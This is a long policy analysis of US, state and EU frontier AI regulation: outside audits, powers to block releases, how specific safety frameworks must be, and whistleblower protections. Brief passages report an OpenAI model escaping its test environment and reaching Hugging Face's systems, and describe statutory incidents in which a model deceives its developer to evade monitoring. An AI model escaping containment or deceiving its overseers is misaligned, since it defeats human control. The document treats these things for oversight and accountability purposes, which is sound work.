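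Even a narrow audit is worth having, because without one, outsiders may learn of a skipped test or an altered score only if an employee reports it. But a yearly audit is slow. A developer could release a model in February, replace it in the autumn and not receive an outside report on either until the following year.

### Verification organisations

An auditor can judge safety only against a standard that the developer did not choose. The draft Great American AI Act would have used private bodies called independent verification organisations, under federal oversight. The privacy professionals' association IAPP observes in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* that the draft relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over release. The Institute for Law & AI argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower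 preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a revised bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, separates checking compliance from judging adequacy. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. The second duty would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

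The verification organisation would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften bad news before officials see it. The developer would have 14 days to say what it was doing about any recommendations, and the organisation another seven to say whether that was adequate. The assessment would also cover models the developer used only internally. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

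In the pathogen example, a verification organisation could tell the developer that the threshold should be four steps, not seven. The July text does not directly oblige the developer to agree, but it leaves room for regulations that would require corrective action.

California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, rewarded developers who volunteered to have a state-approved private body certify their models. Certification would give them a defence if someone sued over injury or property damage that a model had caused. This would attract companies without compelling them, but victims might lose a valid claim because a certifier had made a mistake. The July FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the biggest developers and gives the legal protection to the verifier.

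Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers had no way to report violations of the new regime. This omission also weakens the audits, because auditors who can request any record still need to know which ones to request.

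### Who could stop a release

An evaluator can publish an alarming review of a model that stays on sale. Anthropic's June framework therefore offers governments a way to connect the review to the release. An agency would read the system cards, risk reports and evaluations and look for one of four violations:

- the developer has not completed and published a required document or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
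- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. A developer would gain little by giving its evaluator only three days and a restricted copy of the model, because that would itself be a violation.

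Anthropic's later draft bill was more cautious. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause overriding some state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

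The draft requires proof of an imminent catastrophe, which removes much of what made the June framework useful. Such proof may be impossible to get until very late, especially if nobody has evaluated the model properly, whereas it is easy to prove that an evaluation is missing. Still, the draft does not flatly contradict the June framework, which included licensing and enforcement through the courts as options and allowed for a lighter start.

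By December, members of Congress had gone further than Anthropic. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines the models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan's new version, without Obernolte formally on it | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
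| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious proposal. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government could also require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A single developer's framework can hardly do this, because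 a company that slows down alone may fall behind. The Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. As recently as September, a draft under negotiation in the Senate would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

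None of them is close to passage either. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records that the July version of the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. Bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Too few auditors, or too friendly ones

Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators "does not yet exist", but still wants developers to engage an evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. In a voluntary agreement with the White House, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so the hiring will show whether companies can find willing firms but little about whether those firms can do the job.

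The shortage exists partly because audits have not been mandatory, and few people will build an auditing firm without customers. Anthropic suggests addressing it with government grants, pooled industry money and, eventually, a government agency that can do the evaluations itself. The July bill before the U.S. House of Representatives allows for the shortage by requiring companies to hire a verification organisation only from a year after the government first licenses one with capacity to take on the work. Companies would not have to hire auditors who aren't available, but slow licensing could delay the whole system indefinitely.

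That worry is realistic. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the complaint in its title, and the July text supports it. The bill creates the responsible official, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line of its definitions, and its only funding is a registration fee to cover the cost of registration. The official would still have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing rules for verifiers and the criteria for deciding when a model or framework has changed significantly.

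Developers may also choose the most lenient auditor, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities while the banks that issued them paid the agencies' fees, and AI developers would likewise pay their own auditors. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random. It also suggests disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before an evaluator's staff can take a job with a developer.

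The July FRONTIER Act would bar compliance auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and would ban payments that depend on the audit's result. A verification organisation could lose its licence if models it verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give the verifier a reason to put its doubts in writing. But the bill would also shield the verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct, which would remove one of the pressures that keep financial auditors careful.

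Random assignment would be the most effective of these remedies, because it is the only one that stops evaluators from winning business by being lenient. Anthropic says only that agencies "could" do this, particularly in high-stakes cases. The remedies for leniency also tend to worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so strict independence rules would exclude some of the best candidates.

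### Judging safety without agreed measurements

Even a fully independent auditor would need a method. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology objects that third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that "do not yet exist". If the institute is right, a law could require an audit that nobody knows how to perform, and the public might mistake the resulting certificate for proof of safety.

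Anthropic's version partly avoids this by asking the evaluator for a critical review of whether the developer's report has enough information, rigorous reasoning, appropriate redactions and correct conclusions about risk. A competent biologist who cannot calculate the probability of an attack can still notice that a company tested its model on the wrong part of a weapons programme. The evaluator could also freely publish its criticisms, except for confidential details, so readers would get its reasons as well as its verdict.

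The test in the July FRONTIER Act is harder to measure. It is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would speed up drug discovery but had some small chance of helping to start a pandemic. Two honest verifiers could disagree a thousandfold about that chance and reach opposite conclusions from the same tests. The bill requires each applicant for a licence to propose its own methods and explain how it will keep them current, and officials must revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. That allows the science to develop, but the conclusion about a model could depend on which verifier examined it.

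The lack of agreed measurements is therefore a weak reason to oppose mandatory outside review, but a much stronger reason not to let a single verdict decide a release. It also gives some support to Anthropic's inclusion of procedural violations, because an agency can establish that an evaluator lacked access without determining how dangerous the model is.

### The risk of a government that blocks the wrong model

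A government could also use the power to stop dangerous releases to punish a company it disfavours or protect that company's rivals. This concern became more than theoretical in June 2026, when export controls shut down two of Anthropic's models. Four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department for the legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria behind the controls (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that officials at the department's supposedly independent AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. All three December bills would put their regulator in the Commerce Department.

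Anthropic's safeguards are meant to limit the agency's discretion. The agency might have to go to court for any remedy, with a faster procedure in emergencies. It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk, and would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. But if intelligence officials learned that terrorists were using a model that had passed every evaluation, the agency could not act until an assessment or evaluation changed.

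The July FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary more freedom but put time limits on each order. A provisional order to suspend a model would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in federal court. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

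These limits are weaker than they look while an order is provisional. The Secretary could appoint the officer who conducts the hearing, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until a final order replaced the provisional one. A mistaken provisional order could therefore last more than twice as long as June's nineteen-day shutdown before a judge could lift it on other grounds.

Still, any new power over release should be compared with the powers officials already have. The government published no test for when it would impose or lift the June controls. In August, senators argued in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models requires a statute. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July bill would make its emergency orders the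 "exclusive means" by which any federal official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte had signed the letter about the export controls a month before he introduced the bill. The clause would prevent some repeats of the June controls but not all, because an official could still use export controls for a different stated reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign users.

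## How specific a risk assessment plan has to be

An Illinois-style audit can only be as strict as the framework it checks. If a company has promised only to test its models "as appropriate", an auditor will struggle to show that the company broke its promise, and so will an employee who thinks it skipped a test.

### The parts of a plan

A usable assessment plan starts with a specific threat. "Biological risk" is too broad to test, because a state laboratory and a lone graduate would need very different help from a model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that only two published concrete scenarios. Meta's scenarios include a fully automated attack that breaks into a well-defended corporate network and holds it to ransom. xAI listed five steps towards a biological or chemical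 weapon.

The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat calls for more protection. In 2025 Anthropic set its threshold for CBRN weapons at a model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. This definition specifies whose abilities matter, but two careful testers could disagree about what counts as "significantly". Anthropic decided to give its next model stricter protections even if it had not yet determined whether the model needed them, partly to start refining those protections early.

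The tests are always proxies, because developers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon. A developer can give the model exam questions, set it tasks in a simulated network, ask specialists to try to get dangerous answers from it, or compare how well people do a harmless laboratory task with and without its help. The plan should also specify how much effort testers will put into drawing out the model's abilities, because a model trained to refuse may score zero on questions it would answer fully if the refusals were removed.

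A plan needs a timetable too, because a model can become more capable after the first tests if the developer keeps training it or connects it to new tools. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment after either six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computation. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies rewrite their frameworks, records the wording.

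The plan also has to specify how the company will respond to each result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an if-then commitment, in which a model that reaches a predefined threshold triggers a specific response. Companies tend to define the thresholds more carefully than the responses. A measurable response might require that attempts to get past the model's refusals succeed less than 1 percent of the time, but Stelling and colleagues found no company that had set a figure of this kind.

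Finally, the plan should name the person or body that approves a release and anyone who can overrule them. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can decide without the group.

### What the proposal, California and Europe ask for

Anthropic's 2025 proposal covered nearly all of this in a single line. SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the act, divides the framework into ten topics. The most demanding text is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code that covers systemic risk.

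| SB 53 topic | Anthropic's 2025 proposal | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| National, international and industry standards | Mentions standards without specifying any | The framework must be state of the art |
| Capability thresholds | Mentions capability evaluations, not thresholds | Measurable risk tiers, with reasons for each |
| Mitigations that follow from the results | Mentions mitigations | An outline of the safeguards needed at each tier |
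| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | The company confirms before deployment that it has implemented the framework | The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Third-party assessment | None | Independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Updating the framework | A process for modifying it | An assessment at least once a year, and a log of changes |
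| Security of unreleased model weights | None | A stated goal naming the attackers to keep out, and a list of measures |
| Response to serious incidents | None | First reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal governance | One responsible officer | Defined responsibilities at every level of the company |
| Risks from internal use | None | The rule on acceptable risk covers the developer's own use |

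California's list is about as broad as Europe's, but a developer can satisfy it with a much less specific plan. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, which can have several tiers, but the tiers do not have to be measurable. The EU Code requires measurable tiers, at least one of which must be above the model's current capabilities. A developer therefore has to define the next tier before its model reaches it, and must also estimate when that will happen.

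The Code also sets stricter requirements for testing. Evaluators need enough computing power and staff, and suitable access, which may include the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the criminals in the developer's own scenarios would. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough testing time for most risks and methods, so this is a strong recommendation rather than a fixed minimum.

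Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. A developer that could not find a qualified evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official reading these samples could notice that a low score was due to the model misunderstanding the task or refusing to try.

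Even so, the Code relies heavily on words like "adequate" and "appropriate". Most of the detail goes to the AI Office rather than the public, so outside readers learn less than the table suggests.

Accounts of New York's law differ on whether its framework has to be more detailed than California's. Under both the final act and California's SB 53, developers choose their own thresholds and tests. If New York does require more detail, readers would learn more about how a company arrived at a lenient threshold, but the company would not have to make it stricter.

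### One plan written twice

METR (2025) has published a template framework, drawn mainly from the EU Code, with example wording and placeholders for a developer to complete. How much the result is worth depends on what the developer writes in them. Suppose that an invented company called Tarn has to describe how it handles biological risk. Its first draft reads:

> Tarn takes biological risks seriously. We evaluate our models with industry-leading methods at appropriate points in development. If a model provides meaningful uplift, we apply proportionate safeguards. Senior leaders review the results before deployment, and we may consult outside experts.

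This arguably covers four of California's ten topics for this risk, but nobody outside Tarn could show that any of it was false. Tarn alone decides what is "appropriate", "meaningful" or "proportionate", and saying that it "may" consult experts doesn't commit it to doing so. The claim that leaders review the results is specific enough to be false, but only an insider would know if it were.

Tarn's second draft has six sentences, one for each part of the plan:

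1. We are guarding against a person with a biology degree, but no experience of handling viruses, who uses our model to make and release a dangerous one.
2. A model is in Tier 2 if such people complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless practice task with its help as with a search engine alone.
3. We test this on 60 volunteers, and give half of them a version of the model that does not refuse.
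4. We run the trial before releasing any model that used four times the computation of the last one we tested, and at least every six months.
5. We do not release a Tier 2 model until outside testers have spent 20 business days trying to get past its safeguards and have succeeded in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts.
6. Our chief risk officer, who does not manage research or sales, must approve each release in writing, and we publish the results and the testers' own report the same day.

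| Part of the plan | What anyone could check | What only someone with inside access could check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Whether a more likely attacker is missing | Whether Tarn's own staff had warned of a different threat |
| Threshold | Whether the published ratio is below two | Whether staff made the task harder after seeing early results |
| Tests | The number of volunteers | Whether the volunteers were really novices |
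| Timing | The dates of trials and releases | How much computation each model used |
| Safeguards | The success rate in the testers' report | Whether the testers had the access they needed |
| Approval | Whether the reports appeared on the day of release | The written approval, and any pressure on the officer |

The middle column is useful only because the sixth sentence commits Tarn to publishing. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists what a reader needs to judge a company's summary claim that its model poses a low risk: the scope and method of the evaluation, the testers' qualifications and the scoring criteria. Typically, the method is vague, all the testers work for the company and nobody independent has had access.

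Tarn's second draft still doesn't say how to handle uncertainty in the test results. Suppose that volunteers without the model complete 3 steps out of 10 on average, and those with it complete 5.4. The ratio is 1.8, so the model stays out of Tier 2. But with only 30 people in each group, and individual results that typically vary by two or three steps, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.5. The draft doesn't specify whether Tarn must use the measured ratio or the top of that range, and the choice decides whether it can release the model with ordinary safeguards. The EU Code's safety margin is meant for cases like this, since it has to allow for the limits of the tests.

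A precise rule can also be lenient. According to Zhu, until June 2026 xAI's framework would accept a model with a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Anyone with access to the model could check whether it met this threshold.

### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, tried to measure this across the industry. They took 65 criteria from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them against thresholds, treating them with safeguards, and governance. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases like "we may consider".

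For example, one criterion is whether a company describes in words the most risk it will accept. Meta scored 75 percent for listing the outcomes it must prevent in each area. xAI gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but had no equivalent for loss of control, so it scored 50 percent. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

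| Company | Analysis | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 18% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 27% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 16% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 21% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 16% |
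| NVIDIA | 11% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 14% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 5% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 17% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 39% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 54% |

The analysis column bears most directly on specificity, and its highest score is the lowest of any column. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for numerical capability thresholds, and seven did so for how often they test. But ten scored at least 50 percent for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. On paper, companies describe who makes the decision much better than which facts would determine it. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The EU Code imposes a similar duty on its signatories, who may not retaliate against independent evaluators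 for publishing and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose an ambitious benchmark, so Anthropic's 34 percent does not mean that it does a third of what is reasonable. The last row of the table is more informative, because it shows that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. But some of those commitments may have been easy to make. Sixteen of the 65 top scores belong to companies outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models is less likely to have to act on a strict promise. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

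These grades measure documents, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its documents. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Another company might test thoroughly and publish little about it. The criteria mostly reward having a process, so a developer could score well even if its threshold is far too high or its auditor far too friendly. Rankings also depend on what the graders count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

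The grades have also dated. Anthropic, Naver and xAI have all since replaced the texts that earned them.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic's top score is for its Responsible Scaling Policy, not the document it uses to comply with SB 53. Anthropic published that document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to explain how it would meet the new law. Stelling and colleagues could have graded either document and chose the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive.

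The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic says it sets out tiers for judging a model's capabilities in these areas and explains how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. It covers more than the company's 2025 proposal, which left out cyberattacks. Anthropic says the Responsible Scaling Policy will continue as a voluntary statement of best practice, even where it goes beyond the law or differs from it.

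Keeping two documents is a sensible way to separate what a company must do from what it hopes to do. It also lets the company choose which document each promise goes in. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy probably does not breach SB 53's duty to comply with the framework.

Anthropic's commitments on security audits became vaguer when they moved from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework. In the voluntary policy of May 2025, Anthropic expected the audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling, sample checks on whether its controls worked, and tests by experts with a record in recognised competitions. Zhu traces these commitments to a passage in the compliance framework under which security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". An auditor could have asked for the sample checks, but "regularly" could mean monthly or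 every three years. The old wording was not firm either, since Anthropic had only promised to develop plans for such audits. This is a single passage, so it does not show that the whole compliance framework is vaguer than the policy.

### Whether the law should demand specifics

Companies have dropped specific numbers from their own frameworks, which gives some support to Anthropic's argument that tests quickly become outdated. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for automated AI research as progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024, and in September 2025 it replaced this with "historical rates". Anthropic and Naver scored highest for specifying when they would test, but both have since dropped the triggers that contributed to their scores. Naver used to plan an early assessment whenever a model's performance increased sixfold, and now uses separate criteria for context,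 use and impact.

These changes are hard to interpret, because a company would drop a number whether it had become meaningless or inconvenient. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, which may be easier to check, since outsiders can tell whether a report is late but only Anthropic knows its effective compute. The drawback is that reports on a fixed schedule don't become more frequent when models improve faster.

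A more worrying possibility is that companies will make fewer specific commitments once those commitments are legally binding. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that promises outside testers 20 days and gives them 18 has broken the law. If it had promised "adequate time", it almost certainly would not have, so any competent lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty disappeared six months after the act took effect, which fits this pattern.

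But companies were removing numbers before any of these state laws bound them. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework in August left the thresholds out. Google DeepMind dropped its "2x" a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found that 78 percent of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them before 2026, and 72 percent did so afterwards. This is weak evidence either way, because it rests on twelve revisions, language models did most of the coding under Zhu's supervision, and companies could anticipate the law. Still, it doesn't suggest that the act made matters worse.

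There is a reasonable case for general plans. Stelling and colleagues point out that a framework can help a company learn to manage new risks, which calls for flexibility. They think most current frameworks are better suited to this purpose than to outside accountability. They add that audits can make up for soft public promises by verifying what a company actually does. This would work better for the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations than for the Illinois auditors, who can assess a company only against its own promises.

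A developer can avoid much of the conflict by separating the lasting parts of a plan from those that change often. The threat, the person who approves a release and the consequence of a bad result can stay the same for years. The specific test and its pass mark may need replacing every few months, so a developer could put them in a dated annex, as long as it sets them before seeing a model's scores. SB 53 permits this but does not require it.

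The EU Code comes closer, because it requires developers to set measurable tiers but lets them choose the tiers. This also weakens the incentive to be vague, since a signatory that writes only "meaningful uplift" has not met the requirement. California could add the same requirement without writing any tests into law. Officials would then have to judge whether each threshold was measurable, which is much easier than judging whether it was safe.

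## Which employees are protected when they report, and for reporting what

Only someone who worked at the fictional company Tarn would know whether the volunteers in its trial were really novices. Whether they speak up depends a good deal on what Tarn can lawfully do to them afterwards.

### Dangers that break no law

American whistleblower law developed one industry at a time, and in private companies it mostly protects people who report that their employer has broken a law. Federal law also protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but Congress has passed no general equivalent for private companies. California's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry, but only when they report violations of law. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (Bullock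 and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on a draft of the California Report, warned that a new law for AI companies would probably be redundant if it too protected only reports of lawbreaking.

An AI company can create a serious danger lawfully, for example by releasing a risky model that its own framework permits.

Employees of AI companies began complaining publicly about this gap in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down only after press coverage. The nonprofit news outlet San Francisco Public Press reported that another former OpenAI researcher, William Saunders, later told a Senate hearing that people who refused to sign would lose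 all their equity, and that those who signed could not reveal that they had.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

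### How a ban on false statements protects employees

One of the two whistleblower provisions in Anthropic's 2025 proposal was a minimum standard on whistleblower processes. A company with a poor reporting channel could meet this standard by describing the channel accurately. But the company would also have to follow its framework, so a promise in the framework not to retaliate would be binding.

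The other provision makes it illegal to lie about compliance, so existing whistleblower laws cover more cases. Suppose Tarn promises outside testers 20 business days with each model, gives them 12, and then certifies that it followed its framework. An employee reports this to the state attorney general. Because the provision makes the false certificate illegal, the employee has reported a violation of law, and Tarn may not retaliate. Without the provision, the employee would have revealed only a broken promise, and section 1102.5 would give no protection.

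This solution needs no new whistleblower statute and protects employees whatever their job. But it works only if the company has said something false. If Tarn allows the full 20 days, an employee who thinks that is far too short has nothing illegal to report.

California went further than Anthropic proposed. SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and prohibits large ones from making such statements about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must also comply with their frameworks, so Tarn's employee could report the missing eight days even if Tarn had never certified anything. The ban on false statements probably matters more at a smaller frontier developer, which isn't required to have a framework but is still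 prohibited from misleading people about its models' dangers.

Making the framework binding has a drawback for employees, because a company that promises less gives them fewer violations to report. Bullock and Arnold similarly warned that a law protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. They proposed protecting reports of serious danger whether or not the company has broken its own policy, and SB 53 does this for some employees.

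### Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code

SB 53 added a section to the Labor Code for a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In AGORA's copy of the act, the Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death, injury or property damage;
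- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many employees SB 53 protects, and a court may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the law could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only a few members of a safety team.

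The list of incidents determines who counts as a covered employee. It does not limit what that employee may report, though some accounts of the law suggest otherwise. A comparison in the San Francisco Public Press says that SB 53 gives no protection before harm occurs. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, lists only the first three incidents and objects that concerns should not need such dramatic results before an employee can report them. Under the statute, a covered employee can report either of two things, and neither requires anyone to have come to harm:

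1. the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk;
2. the developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports or false statements.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. An employee who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is still protected. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that whistleblowers would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause, but the statute requires reasonable grounds, not proof.

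That test is hard to meet when nobody can measure the risks well. Sayidali and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen a break-in at one company and warned the attorney general, the likely damage would probably have been too small for the report to count as one about catastrophic risk.

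Covered employees can report to the state attorney general (including through an existing hotline), a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists. The act doesn't define "federal authority", and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress.

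Frontier developers may not retaliate against a covered employee for such a report, or use a policy or contract to prevent one. They must also tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by informing them in writing every year.

Large developers must also provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. The employee gets a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. This makes it harder for a middle manager to hide a complaint, and for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

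An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could use the channel properly on weak evidence, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section if the company punishes them. The act does not expressly forbid a company from identifying who sent a report, which may be easy if only a dozen people are eligible to use the channel.

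An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Suppose Tarn dismisses an evaluator three weeks after she reports it, and says she kept missing deadlines. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. Tarn then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Tarn would probably struggle to prove this if it had kept other evaluators with similar records.

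A court can order temporary relief for her before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that Tarn broke the law. It must consider whether her treatment would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make Tarn pay her legal fees.

Luskin objects that the section doesn't mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, which could lead to long disputes about what a successful employee can recover. The Institute for Law & AI is less worried because it reads the section as extending the Labor Code's existing remedies to reports of catastrophic risk. The text gives this reading some support, since the section's remedies are in addition to those under other state laws.

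### Illinois, New York and Europe

Illinois copied most of this section into SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted text, adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of reports but leaves out the rules on burden of proof, temporary relief and lawyers' fees. It also creates no private right to sue over violations of the act.

An Illinois employee would therefore probably rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which is broader. It protects any employee who reports, in good faith, a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues say that states mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking and describe New York as the exception, but Illinois is also an exception.

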